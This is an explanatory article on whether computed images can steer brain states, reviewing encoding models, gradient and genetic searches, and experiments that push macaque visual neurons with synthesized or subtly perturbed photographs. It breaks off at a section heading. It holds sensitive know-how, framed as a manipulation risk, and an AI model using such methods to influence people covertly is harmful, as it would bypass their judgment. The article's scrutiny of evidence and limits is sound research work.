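# Can optimized media steer human brain states, and is that a manipulation risk?

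## What it means to steer a brain through the senses

Neuroscientists can now compute images, sentences and videos that push chosen neurons or brain regions toward a target level of activity. The subject only has to look or listen, with no implant or drug. The technique grew out of basic research on vision, which found that artificial neural networks (programs made of layers of simple connected units that learn from examples) predict fairly well how visual neurons respond to a picture. Researchers can therefore use such a network to search for a picture that should produce the response they want. Whether this could be used for manipulation, meaning influence that bypasses or exploits a person's judgment instead of informing it, depends on what such stimuli can do to people.

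Steering a brain through the senses, as the term is used here, means choosing a target state of brain activity in advance and then searching for a stimulus that produces it better than ordinary stimuli would. The search is called stimulus synthesis. This definition is narrower than changing brain activity, which every sight and sound does. For example, Kar and DiCarlo (2024) point out in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* that showing someone a photograph of a cat reliably leads to the report "cat", and replacing the photograph with a grey screen reliably ends it. A film director who sets out to frighten an audience also aims at an effect, but works from craft and never specifies a brain state. The director is a useful baseline because a computed stimulus that does no more than a good director can do adds little new power.

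Five questions help in judging any experiment of this kind.

1. How strong is the effect against the natural range, the span of responses that the neuron or region gives to ordinary stimuli? A jump from 50 to 100 electrical spikes per second sounds impressive until one learns that a photograph of fruit takes the same neuron to 150. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, therefore count in units of σ, the standard deviation of a recording site's responses to about 50 natural images. Four σ cover about 95% of those responses, so a shift of 4σ is roughly as large as the whole natural range.
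2. How precise is it? Gaziv and colleagues split each change in a group of neurons into the part that lies along the intended direction and the part at right angles to it, which is the side effect. If the aim is to raise neuron A alone, and A rises by 3σ while B rises by 1σ, the intended effect is 3 and the side effect 1.
3. Does the viewer notice? Gaziv and colleagues call their image changes "nearly imperceptible", but that rests on looking at the pictures, and they leave formal tests of perception to later work. There is also a difference between noticing a change and noticing an influence. A viewer may see a strange image perfectly well and have no idea what it does.
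4. How long does it last? Electrode studies often count spikes for about a tenth of a second after an image appears. A response in that window leaves open what happens a minute later, and for mood or belief the spans of interest are hours and weeks.
5. Does it transfer to people whom nobody has measured? A picture tuned to electrodes in one animal may work on that animal only. Influence on a large public would need stimuli that work on strangers.

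### From stimulus to belief

A stimulus such as a picture can influence a decision through a series of steps. The stimulus causes a neural response, which contributes to a percept (what the person sees or hears). The percept may stir a feeling or draw attention, and these may alter a belief or an action. Evidence that a stimulus produces one of these effects does not show that it produces the next.

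Stimulation experiments provide direct evidence that activity in high-level visual areas helps produce what an animal perceives. DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012), in *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, cite work in which artificially activating neurons high in the monkey visual system predictably biased what the animals reported seeing. *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior* (2025) describes using a computer model to guide where small electrical currents were applied in two macaques. The currents changed the animals' choices in a recognition task.

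A change in neural activity need not change what a person perceives. Gaziv and colleagues strongly changed neurons' activity with pictures that looked almost the same as the originals, and they suggest that many different neural states may correspond to the same percept. If so, a stimulus could change neural activity exactly as intended without changing perception. More unsettlingly, they speculate that the change might still reach other regions, such as the amygdala (a structure deep in the temporal lobe that plays a part in emotion). Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025) report in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* that the top of the visual pathway sends fibres to memory areas, the frontal cortex and several structures below the cortex. These connections would allow the change to spread, but they don't show that it does.

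*Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* describes images that researchers synthesized to raise the predicted activity of the human amygdala, a region involved in emotion. Activity there doesn't establish that viewers feel an emotion, so researchers would also have to ask them or observe their behavior. Feelings don't always change behavior either, since a person can feel uneasy at an advertisement and buy nothing.

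Evidence that media persuade people is also not evidence that targeting the brain makes media more persuasive. A newspaper column that changes a reader's mind changes the reader's neurons, even though its author didn't target them.

### The visual pathway

Most of the research concerns the ventral visual stream, the brain pathway that supports object recognition. Signals run from the retina through a relay in the thalamus to the primary visual cortex (V1) at the back of the head, then to areas V2 and V4, and finally to the inferior temporal cortex (IT). DiCarlo and colleagues estimate that each area adds a delay of about 10 milliseconds, and that a first wave of activity appears across much of IT about 100 milliseconds after an image reaches the eye.

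Neurons further along the pathway respond to more complex features. *Hierarchical feature binding in a spiking neural network model* describes V1 neurons as responding to edges at particular angles, V4 neurons to the curvature of an object's outline, and IT neurons to more elaborate shapes. DiCarlo and colleagues argue that the typical IT neuron responds to many unrelated images rather than detecting one thing, such as a face or a chair, and that an object's identity lies in the pattern of activity across the population. A simple weighted sum over a few hundred neurons is enough to read out that identity. So driving one IT neuron to a record level does not make anyone see or think of a particular object. IT contains roughly 10 million neurons, and Gaziv and colleagues worked with about ten recording sites at a time.

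Much of the evidence comes from rhesus macaques. Kar and DiCarlo give three reasons for studying them: macaques match people at recognizing objects, they are close evolutionary relatives with similar brain areas, and researchers can make recordings in them that are not feasible in people.

### Electrodes, fMRI and EEG

An electrode in the cortex picks up the spikes of one neuron or a small cluster around its tip. Researchers usually reduce these to a firing rate, the number of spikes per second. DiCarlo and colleagues find that rates over windows of about 50 milliseconds carry enough information to support recognition. This is the most direct way of measuring neurons discussed here, but it requires surgery and samples only a tiny patch of tissue.

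Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) covers the whole brain without surgery, but it measures neural activity only indirectly. The scanner tracks blood oxygen in small cubes of tissue called voxels, and the signal peaks about five seconds after the stimulus. According to *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations*, a 2026 review, the signal follows a region's input and local processing more closely than the spikes the region sends out. Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025), in *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, measured oxygen use alongside the ordinary fMRI signal in 40 people who did mental arithmetic or recalled their own past. In about 40% of the voxels where the signal changed significantly, oxygen use moved in the opposite direction. This mismatch was especially common in the default mode network, which includes many of the regions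 active during the memory task. Someone who wanted to influence personal memory would presumably target this network, where a rise or fall in the signal is a poor guide to what the neurons did.

Electroencephalography (EEG) records voltage from the scalp. It can track fast changes in brain activity. DiCarlo and colleagues cite scalp recordings with signs of object identification within 150 milliseconds. But the skull and scalp blur the signal, so EEG is better at showing when something happened than where.

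### Encoding models

*Unveiling Secrets of Brain Function With Generative Modeling* (2024) defines an encoding model as a function that takes any stimulus and predicts the brain's response, which should be close to the measured one. Typically, researchers take a network already trained to recognize objects, show the same pictures to the network and to an animal, and fit a weighted sum of the network's internal activations to each recorded neuron's response.

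*Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg, 2017) describes an early example of a network trained directly on neural recordings to predict responses to pictures. It modelled 355 neurons in macaque V1, and on pictures held back from training, its predictions correlated with the real firing rates at 0.56 on average. Even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.85, because neurons are noisy. In the higher visual areas V4 and IT, Kar and DiCarlo report that the best models account for 50–60% of the explainable variance, the part of the variation that recurs when the same picture is shown again.

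Some brain models can now predict responses to sound and language as well as images, including in people whose scans were not used for training. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model built at Meta that takes in video, sound and text. Its training and test data comprise over 1,000 hours of fMRI from 720 people. For groups outside its training data, it predicted the average response better than a scan of most individual members did. In the cleanest dataset, the correlation was near 0.4, about twice that of the median member. A designer could therefore use such a model to develop stimuli for an average person who had never been scanned. However, *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (Strawa, 2026) reports that TRIBE v2's predictions lack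 a left–right map of the visual field, a basic feature of real visual cortex. The likely cause it identifies is that the model averages video features over space.

Another weakness is specific to optimized stimuli. A model's accuracy is measured on ordinary pictures, but a search for the most extreme prediction moves away from ordinary pictures and tends to stop at images for which the model overestimates the response. Kar and DiCarlo note that models have predicted V4 responses poorly for images far outside the usual kind. A result obtained in silico, from the model alone, is therefore a hypothesis about the brain. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026), which reports images synthesized to excite that model's predicted regions, likewise states that claims about cortex would need human viewers or measured fMRI.

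### Searching for the stimulus

Almost all stimulus synthesis is a version of one problem:

x* = arg max S(f(x)), with x in C

Here x is the stimulus, which for an image is a list of pixel values. The encoding model f maps x to a predicted response, S scores that response, and C is the set of stimuli the designer allows. The solution x* is the stimulus in C with the highest score.

The score expresses the goal. It can be one neuron's firing rate or closeness to a preset rate. Kindel and colleagues, for example, synthesized images for targets between the 20th and 80th percentiles of a neuron's own range. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes searches for the images that should excite a neuron most and least. Gaziv and colleagues reward movement in the intended direction and add a heavy penalty once the side effect exceeds a set limit.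 *NEvo* (2026) names two common kinds of limits: statistical constraints on the image and generative models, which are networks that produce images resembling their training data. Another kind is a pixel budget, which caps how far the result may depart from a starting photograph.

When f is a network, a computer can solve the problem by gradient ascent. Take an image of two pixels, left and right, with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and a model neuron that prefers a bright left side next to a dark right side:

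f(x₁, x₂) = 10 + 50 · x₁ · (1 − x₂) spikes per second

In this example, the score is the firing rate itself. For uniform grey, (0.5, 0.5), the model predicts 10 + 50 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 22.5. The gradient lists how fast the score changes as each pixel brightens, which is 50 × (1 − 0.5) = 25 for the left pixel and −50 × 0.5 = −25 for the right. Brightening the left pixel and darkening the right one will therefore both raise the score. With a step size of 0.004, each pixel moves by 0.004 × 25 = 0.1, which gives the image (0.6, 0.4) and a prediction of 10 + 50 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 28. The computer then recalculates the gradient at the new image, now 30 and −30, and steps again. Without further limits, it ends with a white left pixel, a black right pixel and a prediction of 60 spikes per second. Under a pixel budget of 0.1, it stops after the first step, at 28. Gaziv and colleagues follow the same logic with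 150,528 pixel values and typically 5,000 steps.

Researchers have no formula for a living neuron from which to compute a gradient, but they can use search methods that need only a score for each image. Xiao and Kreiman (2020) describe one such method in *XDream*. A generative network turns strings of numbers, called codes, into images. The neuron's response to each image is the score for that image's code, and a genetic algorithm uses the scores to propose the next batch of codes. Xiao and Kreiman tested the method on artificial units rather than real neurons. For a unit that detects goldfish, the best of more than 1.4 million photographs produced an activation of 40.55, while the image evolved over 500 rounds of 20 images produced 72.42. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, ran this kind of search live on neurons in macaques.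 Their experiment is an example of a closed loop, in which the responses to one set of stimuli shape the next.

Gradient ascent on a model needs no subject during the search, but the model's errors carry over into the result. The live search avoids those errors, but the subject must view every candidate, and the result fits that subject. Ten thousand viewings are feasible with electrodes. With fMRI, they would take almost 14 hours in the scanner if each required a five-second wait for the response to peak, which is one good reason to rely on encoding models when studying people.

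The same mathematics first became notorious as a way to fool machines. In an adversarial perturbation, S is a network's confidence in a wrong label and C keeps the pixel changes small, so the network might label a barely altered picture of a dog "church". Tiny changes are enough because their effects add up. If changing one pixel value adds only 0.001 to the score, well-chosen changes to all 150,528 add about 150. Kar and DiCarlo report that such perturbations typically amount to less than a few percent of the distance between two arbitrary natural images, and that people are largely, though not completely, insensitive to the ones that fooled early networks. A robust network is one that has been trained on adversarial perturbations until small changes no longer easily mislead it. Perturbations that still work on it are less likely to exploit a quirk of the software and more likely to alter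 something that a brain also uses. Gaziv and colleagues chose a robust network as their encoding model, and Kar and DiCarlo note that small perturbations designed on newer, more brain-like models can strongly change human perception.

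## Images built to drive single neurons in monkeys

Two papers published a day apart in May 2019 showed that computed images can make visual neurons in monkeys fire faster than ordinary pictures do. A group at MIT fitted a network to the neurons, used it to optimize images, and showed those images to the animals. A group at Harvard Medical School used the neurons' live responses, rather than a fitted model, to guide the search for images. Later work has moved from maximizing a neuron's response to setting it at a chosen level, which turned out to be a much stricter test of the model used to generate the images.

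### Designing the image in a model

Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural population control via deep image synthesis*, recorded from three macaques with electrodes in V4, an area midway along the ventral stream. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution samples?*, a later analysis of the same recordings, describes the 640 greyscale images they first showed the monkeys to collect data for an encoding model. Each image had a computer-rendered object, such as a chair, a face or a plane, at a random size and position on a random natural background. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after an image appeared and averaged the counts over 31 to 51 showings of each image to reduce noise.

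They then modeled each site (the neuron or small cluster of neurons at one electrode) using the internal activity of AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. They ran the search entirely on the model and showed the monkeys only the resulting images.

The first goal was to drive one site as hard as possible, regardless of how other sites responded. According to Science News' *An AI used art to control monkeys’ brain cells*, the synthesized images drove 40 of 59 sites harder than any ordinary image did. The typical response was 39% above the site's maximum for ordinary images. The synthesized images also outperformed patterns that earlier researchers had designed by hand to excite neurons in this pathway.

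The paper describes these rates as "beyond naturally occurring levels", which is true of the 640 pictures the monkeys saw. But those are a small sample of what a monkey could look at, and a larger or more varied set might narrow the 39% gap.

Driving one site hard is easier than driving it alone, since an image that excites one site will often excite its neighbours too. Bashivan and colleagues therefore searched for images that would raise one site's activity while keeping the others' low. For this purpose, an image that takes the target to 70 spikes per second and its neighbours to 20 would be better than one that takes the target to 90 and its neighbours to 80. Many of the sites had overlapping receptive fields (the patches of the scene to which neurons respond), so it wasn't enough to put a pattern in one site's patch and leave the rest of the screen blank. The image had to exploit differences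 in the features that excite each site. Science News reports that at 25 of 33 sites, the synthesized images isolated the target significantly better than ordinary images did.

This second result matters more for the question of manipulation, because producing a particular effect on a brain requires driving some neurons and not others. A picture that excites a whole area at once may do little more than a bright, busy photograph does.

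Walker, Cobos and colleagues (2019), in *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models*, used a similar method in mice, with recordings from thousands of neurons. They trained a single network on all the neurons together, with three shared layers and a separate weighted sum for each neuron. The target cells in V1 responded significantly more strongly to the images that the model rated most exciting than to the comparison stimuli. Medical Xpress (2019) quotes the team as finding that certain neurons early in the cortex responded best to checkerboards or sharp corners, rather than the simple edges they had expected from the standard account. The method is now routine in mouse research. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a 2026 follow-up, used it with 5,100 photographs.

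### Evolving the image on a live neuron

Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, scored every candidate image by the neuron's own response, which avoided the errors of a fitted model. Their method, XDREAM, is the genetic search that Xiao and Kreiman later tested at length on artificial units. Other researchers had already used genetic algorithms to find stimuli for neurons in V4 and IT. Ponce and colleagues added a generator trained on more than a million photographs, which gave the search a far wider range of images to explore.

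One generation of the search runs as follows.

1. The generator turns 40 codes, each a list of 4,096 numbers, into 40 colour images. The codes for the very first generation produce blurry grey textures.
2. The monkey keeps its eyes on a spot while each image appears once, for 100 milliseconds, followed by a blank of 100 to 200 milliseconds. Forty ordinary reference images appear among the synthetic ones.
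3. For each image, the computer takes the firing rate between 70 and 200 milliseconds after the image appears and subtracts the rate during the first 60 milliseconds, before the response begins. The difference is the image's score.
4. The ten codes with the highest scores go into the next generation unchanged.
5. The computer makes 30 new codes to fill the remaining places. Each has two parents and takes about three quarters of its numbers from one and a quarter from the other. Every number in the new code then has a one-in-four chance of a random change.

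Images with higher scores are more likely to be chosen as parents, but low-scoring images can still be chosen. An image that scores two standard deviations above its generation's average is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as an average image. This keeps some variety in the population, so a single image that scores high by chance early on doesn't dominate the search.

Each generation of 80 images takes 16 to 24 seconds to show, at 200 to 300 milliseconds per image. A full run of 250 generations needs 20,000 presentations and at least an hour of steady fixation. Sessions lasted one to three hours, depending on how long the monkey was willing to keep fixating on the spot.

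Ponce and colleagues ran 46 of these experiments on IT sites in six monkeys. In 45 of them, the response to the synthetic images rose significantly, by an average of 25 to 84 spikes per second depending on the animal. One neuron towards the back of IT at first responded more strongly to the reference images than to the textures. By the end of the session, its response to the synthetic images had risen by about 52 spikes per second, while its response to the reference images had fallen by about 16, presumably because the neuron had adapted to them. The final image was a brown shape topped by a smaller pink and brown one with dark spots. Searches on other days ended with a similar image. Of 2,550 natural images, the neuron responded most strongly to those of monkeys' faces and torsos.

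Ordinary images sometimes drove neurons about as strongly as images produced by hours of optimization. The strongest response to an evolved image was significantly higher than the strongest response to a reference image in 24 of the 46 experiments and significantly lower in one. In the other 21, the difference was not significant. One site responded slightly more, by about four spikes per second, to photographs of a person who looked after the animals every day and wore a protective mask and gown. The images that evolved at that site bore some resemblance to the same person.

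Ponce and colleagues tested in two ways whether the evolved images reflected the neuron's preferences or were accidents of the search. First, they ran the search in V1 of a seventh monkey, where simpler tests can establish which line angle a neuron prefers. The dominant angles in the evolved images roughly matched the preferred ones (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.01 for shuffled data). Second, they used each evolved image from IT to predict responses to new photographs. Photographs similar to the evolved image, as measured by an image-recognition network, drove the neuron more than dissimilar ones, and the evolved image itself drove it most.

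The method also worked on groups of neurons. When images were scored by the average response across all sites on an array of up to 32 electrodes, firing increased at 61% of individual sites in one monkey, 93% in another and 99.5% in a third. Ponce and colleagues suggest that the same search could run on coarser signals, even fMRI. However, raising an average is a much looser goal than that of Bashivan and colleagues, who tried to raise the response at one site while holding down the rest.

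Ponce and colleagues report that images evolved by the live search could drive neurons harder than images optimized on network models of those neurons. But the live search has its own bias, because it can find only images that the generator can produce. Some evolved images contained a stock patch to the right of centre that came from the generator, and the same patch appeared in simulations with no neuron involved. Wang and Ponce addressed this dependence by running two searches on the same neuron at once, each with a different generator. They mixed the images from both searches at random, so that a change in the monkey's alertness or in recording quality would affect both searches alike.

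### Setting a neuron to a chosen rate

In *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (Kempner Institute, 2026), Jacob Prince, Binxu Wang and colleagues at Harvard used models to design images meant to bring a monkey's neuron to each of 11 firing rates. Some of these rates were within the neuron's natural range and some were far beyond it. For example, if a neuron's responses to photographs ran from 20 to 100 spikes per second, the targets might run from 0 to 160 in steps of 16. Hitting each target is harder than finding an image that maximizes the neuron's firing.

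The images are made with a technique called feature accentuation. It starts with an ordinary photograph and uses the encoding model's gradients to exaggerate or suppress the features that determine the predicted response, until the prediction reaches the target. Eleven targets give eleven versions of the same photograph. If the model has captured what the neuron responds to, the measured firing rate should rise steadily as the target rises. If the model relies on something else, the rate will vary irregularly or stay flat, even if the model predicted responses to ordinary photographs well.

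An early stage of the project compared just two networks. In *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025) recorded from face patches, parts of IT where many neurons respond strongly to faces. They fitted one set of models on a standard ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, and another on a robust version of it. Both sets learned from 800 photographs and, at many sites, predicted responses to new ones almost equally well. The team then chose the five most reliable sites, made sweeps from ten photographs with each network and showed them to the monkey the next day.

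The correlation between intended and measured responses averaged 0.855 with the robust network and 0.470 with the standard one. In a second monkey, the figures were 0.711 and 0.308. In the first monkey, the intended level accounted for roughly 73% of the variation in the neurons' responses with the robust network and 22% with the standard one, estimated by squaring the average correlations.

Prince and colleagues also made images for which one model predicted a high firing rate and the other a low one. Only the robust model's predictions correlated positively with the neurons' responses. In the sweeps, the robust model had visibly strengthened whole contours, such as the outline of a face, while the standard model had mostly altered local texture, such as hair and fur.

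The project then grew to five macaques and ten networks. *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (Wang, 2025) describes recordings in V4, in the front part of IT and in V3, another visual area. The animals saw about 1,000 photographs on the first day, and the researchers fitted the models overnight and tested the sweeps in a second session. AlexNet predicted responses to new photographs less well than the other networks, which were about equally accurate but differed widely in how well their images controlled neurons. Images from the robust networks were consistently the ones that changed neurons' activity as intended, with correlations above 0.8 at some sites. The robust networks included a ResNet and a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches), which have quite different designs, so the advantage doesn't seem to be specific to one design.

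### Why equal predictions gave unequal control

Bashivan and colleagues suggested in 2019 that more accurate models would give more accurate control. This does not necessarily follow, because accuracy on ordinary photographs tests only the features that vary in them. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) work this out for the weighted sum that links a network's features to a neuron, in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*.

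A small example shows the idea. Suppose an image has two features: its overall shape, which varies a lot from one photograph to the next (a standard deviation of 1), and its fine texture, which hardly varies at all (a standard deviation of 0.02). The real neuron ignores texture, and its response changes by 10 spikes per second for each unit of shape. Now compare two models of it:

Model A: change in rate = 10 · shape

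Model B: change in rate = 10 · shape + 40 · texture

Model B is badly wrong about texture, but ordinary photographs barely reveal the error. In these photographs, texture shifts the model's predictions by only about 40 × 0.02 = 0.8 spikes per second, compared with 10 for shape, so the predictions still correlate with the neuron's true responses at more than 0.99. The noise in real recordings would hide the difference. Such errors get into models because the photographs constrain the texture weight so weakly that recording noise can push it almost anywhere.

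Next, we use each model to search for an image that should raise the neuron's rate by 20 spikes per second. The search changes each feature in proportion to its weight in the model. With Model A, it increases shape by 2, and the neuron's rate rises by 20. Model B gives texture more weight than shape, so the search adds 0.47 of texture and only 0.12 of shape. Model B also predicts a rise of 20, but the neuron ignores texture, so its rate rises by only about 1.2. The image now contains more than 20 times the usual spread of fine texture.

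This fits what the Harvard team saw. Wang and colleagues report that the models that failed at control tended to add fine, high-frequency patterns to which the neurons responded weakly. They also report that some of these models could still predict which images made by other models would work. The same happens in the example, where Model B's prediction for Model A's image is exactly right because that image changes shape but not texture. The theory is simplified and linear, whereas the networks that supply the features are far from linear. But it explains all three findings with one mechanism and predicts how the number of photographs, the number of features and the noise in the recordings determine when control will fail.

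Robust networks probably do better because their training works against this kind of error. Adding 0.1 of texture to a photograph would change Model B's prediction by 4 spikes per second and leave Model A's unchanged. A network trained on such perturbations has to learn features that barely respond to them, so the fitted weights have less spurious sensitivity to amplify. Prince and colleagues suggest that adversarial training may push a network towards more coherent, global features that are closer to those in IT.

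Two other findings support this account. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) reports that encoding models with similar accuracy differed greatly in how much small adversarial changes shifted their predictions, and that models built on robust networks were much less sensitive. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) made adversarial attacks directly on the activity of neurons in monkeys, and found that the neurons were not clearly more robust than the adversarially trained networks. So real neurons do react to some small changes, and a good model has to be sensitive to the same ones.

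The sweeps support a narrower conclusion than the one neuroscientist Ed Connor drew when the 2019 results appeared. He told Science News that they would "convince skeptics, including myself" that such networks process images much as the primate brain does. AlexNet was good enough to push many V4 sites past their usual maximum, but that requires only that the best image produce a high response. Setting a neuron to eleven levels in order requires the model to predict each level correctly, and most of the newer networks did that poorly.

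A high prediction score is therefore weak evidence that a brain model can design effective stimuli. A low control score is only partly reassuring, because some models that control neurons poorly can still pick out the images that will work. A designer could generate candidates by some other means and use the model only to rank them.

### Limits of the monkey experiments

Arash Afraz, a neuroscientist at the US National Institute of Mental Health, told Science News that the direct way to induce a chosen pattern of brain activity is to open the skull and put something in, and that images now offer a noninvasive alternative. Showing the images is noninvasive, but designing every one of them required recordings from inside the brain. Most of the monkeys that Ponce and colleagues studied had one operation to attach a headpost, several weeks of training and then another operation to implant the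 electrodes. Research on human brain regions must mostly rely on scanners instead.

Each image was also tailored to one recording site in one animal, using either a model fitted to that site or a search run on it, and the researchers then tested the image on the same site. They often chose sites for their reliability, so the best correlations come from good recordings rather than typical neurons. These results don't show whether the images would work in another animal.

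Viewing conditions were just as controlled. Ponce and colleagues gave their monkeys drops of water or juice for keeping their gaze within one degree of a spot on a screen 53 centimetres away, while images about 2.8 centimetres wide appeared over the neuron's receptive field. The search produced images suited to this arrangement, with the shape that recurred at a site appearing in the half of the image opposite the implanted side of the brain, which is the half that side processes. When the researchers moved, resized or rotated the images, the neurons' order of preference was less stable for evolved images than for natural ones. Someone scrolling on a phone moves their eyes several times a second and holds the screen at varying distances, so an image that relies on exact placement would lose some of its effect.

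The measured effects were brief. Bashivan and colleagues stopped counting spikes 170 milliseconds after an image appeared, and Ponce and colleagues stopped at 200. In the evolution experiments, the next image followed almost at once, which left no time to look for a lasting change. The monkeys' only task was to keep looking at the spot, so the recordings don't show what they perceived or felt. Bashivan suggested to Science News that tailored images might one day help people with anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. That would require an effect on mood that outlasts the image, and his team's experiment didn't measure mood or how long any effect lasted.

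Finally, most of these images are conspicuous. The V4 stimuli were strange abstract patterns, and Ponce and colleagues describe their evolved images as "far from naturalistic". A viewer would notice one in a news feed at once. The sweeps are closer to ordinary media because they begin with photographs, but the researchers could still see and describe the changes to contours and fur. Visibility is the limit that has weakened most since 2019, because Gaziv and colleagues have shifted the activity of chosen IT sites with barely visible changes to photographs.

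## Small changes to ordinary images that shift chosen neurons

A very small change to an ordinary photograph can greatly change a neuron's response. Guo and colleagues demonstrated this at 21 recording sites in a monkey's IT cortex. They measured the pixel budget, the total change allowed to an image, by the usual machine-learning method of squaring the change to each pixel value, adding the squares and taking the square root. Each pixel has three values (red, green and blue) that run from 0 to 1, so turning a single pixel from black to white uses √3, or about 1.73. The smallest budget they tested was 1. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a standard network input, that is about 0.0026 per value, less than one of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital picture.

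Changes this small affected the neurons only if a good model had designed them. The monkey viewed original and altered photographs for about five hours a day, and after each session the researchers retrained their network on the new recordings. From the second day to the sixth, the effect of changes with a budget of 1 grew 2.7-fold. Random noise had a significantly smaller effect, which may be why earlier researchers, who had no such model, underestimated how sensitive these neurons are.

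Larger budgets could override a site's usual preference for one category of picture. One site responded weakly to pictures of dogs, but at a budget of 2.5, altered dog pictures drove it as strongly as pictures from its preferred category. Across 17 sites, the average budget needed for this was about 4. At a budget of 10, altered pictures from the sites' least preferred categories produced about 310 spikes per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from their most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually didn't look like anything from the preferred category.

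Guo and colleagues also tested whether people could see the changes. Fifty online participants saw two pictures for a tenth of a second each and reported whether they were identical. At a budget of 1, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They scored 97.4% when the two pictures were plainly different, so they were paying attention. But the 51% applies to brief glimpses at the smallest budget, and the reversals of preference needed budgets several times larger.

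It is unclear why vision seems so stable if neurons near the top of the visual pathway react to such small changes. Guo and colleagues suggest that perception may be less stable than it seems, or that the brain may correct the errors by pooling many neurons or at a later stage. They also designed each change for one site without limiting its effect on the others. Gaziv and colleagues, from the same MIT laboratory, addressed this limitation in June 2025. They aimed to shift the activity of a whole group of sites in a chosen direction while disturbing it as little as possible in any other.

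### Record one day, test the next

Each of the three macaques had two or three 96-electrode arrays in IT. On the first day, a monkey kept its gaze near a small dot while 10,000 to 11,000 photographs appeared twice each. Each presentation lasted 100 milliseconds, with 100 milliseconds of grey in between. The researchers counted spikes from 70 to 170 milliseconds after each photograph appeared. They kept about ten recording sites per experiment, mainly those that responded most consistently to repeats of the same photograph.

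The researchers fitted the encoding model overnight, using a weighted sum of features from a robust ResNet-50 to predict each site's response. They tested each fitted model on 1,000 photographs not used to fit it. After correction for noise in the recordings, average accuracy ranged from 0.65 to 0.79 across the six models, where 1 would be perfect.

The researchers then chose a target direction, such as raising sites 2, 5 and 7 together while leaving the rest alone, and used a computer to search for a separate small change to each photograph. The next day, the monkey saw the originals and the altered versions in random order, typically 40 times each. Repetition matters more on the second day because comparing one altered photograph with its original requires a reliable measurement of both, whereas noise averages out over thousands of photographs when fitting a model.

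### The intended effect and the side effect

Suppose a group has three sites and the aim is to raise only the first. The target direction is then u = (1, 0, 0). Let Δ be the measured change, meaning the response to the altered photograph minus the response to the original, in units of each site's σ. The two measures are:

intended effect = Δ · u

side effect = length of Δ − (Δ · u)u

If Δ = (3, 0.4, −0.3), the first site rose by 3σ, the second rose by 0.4σ and the third fell by 0.3σ. The intended effect is 3 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 − 0.3 × 0 = 3. The side effect is the length of the remainder, (0, 0.4, −0.3), which is √(0.16 + 0.09) = 0.5.

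The same change would score worse if the aim had been to raise the first two sites equally, because most of the increase went to one site. In that case, u would be (0.71, 0.71, 0), the intended effect about 2.4 and the side effect about 1.9.

Gaziv and colleagues also scale the side effect for the number of sites. With ten sites, there are nine directions besides the intended one, so even small errors in each add up to a long side-effect vector. They therefore divide its length by the square root of one less than the number of sites. In the three-site example, 0.5 becomes 0.5/√2, or about 0.35. On this scale, a change in a random direction would typically have an intended effect and a side effect of about the same size, so a ratio of 1 to 1 means no precision.

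Before applying these measures, the researchers usually also adjust the data for correlations between sites, so that 1σ is one standard deviation of natural variation along any direction, including one that combines several sites.

The search aims for an intended effect of 1,000σ, which is impossible to reach, so a stronger effect always earns more reward. The researchers limited the predicted side effect to a value between 0.1σ and 0.5σ. With a limit of zero, the search could find no change that had any effect. Looser limits gave stronger intended effects.

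### How far the neurons moved

Of the team's six experiments, one targeted single sites, four targeted combinations of sites, and the last imitated natural viewing. In the single-site experiment, the average change was almost exactly in the intended direction. The unintended shifts were smaller and had no consistent direction.

In the four experiments on combinations, the intended effect was typically 2.7σ. That is about two thirds of the 4σ range that covers most natural responses, a large shift for a photograph that still looks much like the original. Individual sites can move less than the combination does. When a target combines five sites equally, an intended effect of 2.7σ corresponds to about 1.2σ at each site. If a site's σ were 20 spikes per second, its rate would rise by about 24 spikes per second.

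The intended effect averaged 2.6 times the side effect when the researchers scored each photograph separately. The ratio rose to 4.9 when they first averaged the changes across photographs, because side effects in different directions partly cancelled out. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that a brain area that pools its input from IT over a second or two, long enough for five to ten glances, would receive a cleaner signal than any one photograph produces, but they didn't record from such an area.

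These ratios use the scaled side effect, which makes the control look tighter than it would without scaling. At 2.6 to 1, an intended effect of 2.7σ comes with a scaled side effect of about 1σ. For ten sites, the scaling divides by 3, so the unscaled side effect is about 3σ. The group moved much further in the intended direction than in any other single direction, but its total unintended movement was slightly larger than its intended movement.

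The choice of targets also helped raise the 2.7σ average. The researchers used the model to rank 637 possible directions by how far it predicted the neurons could be pushed in each. In three of the four experiments, they tested the eight highest-ranked directions and the two lowest-ranked. The model generally ranked directions correctly, so the average is weighted towards directions in which these neurons were easy to move. Someone who needed one particular pattern of activity would be limited by how far the neurons could be pushed in that direction.

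### Imitating natural eye movements

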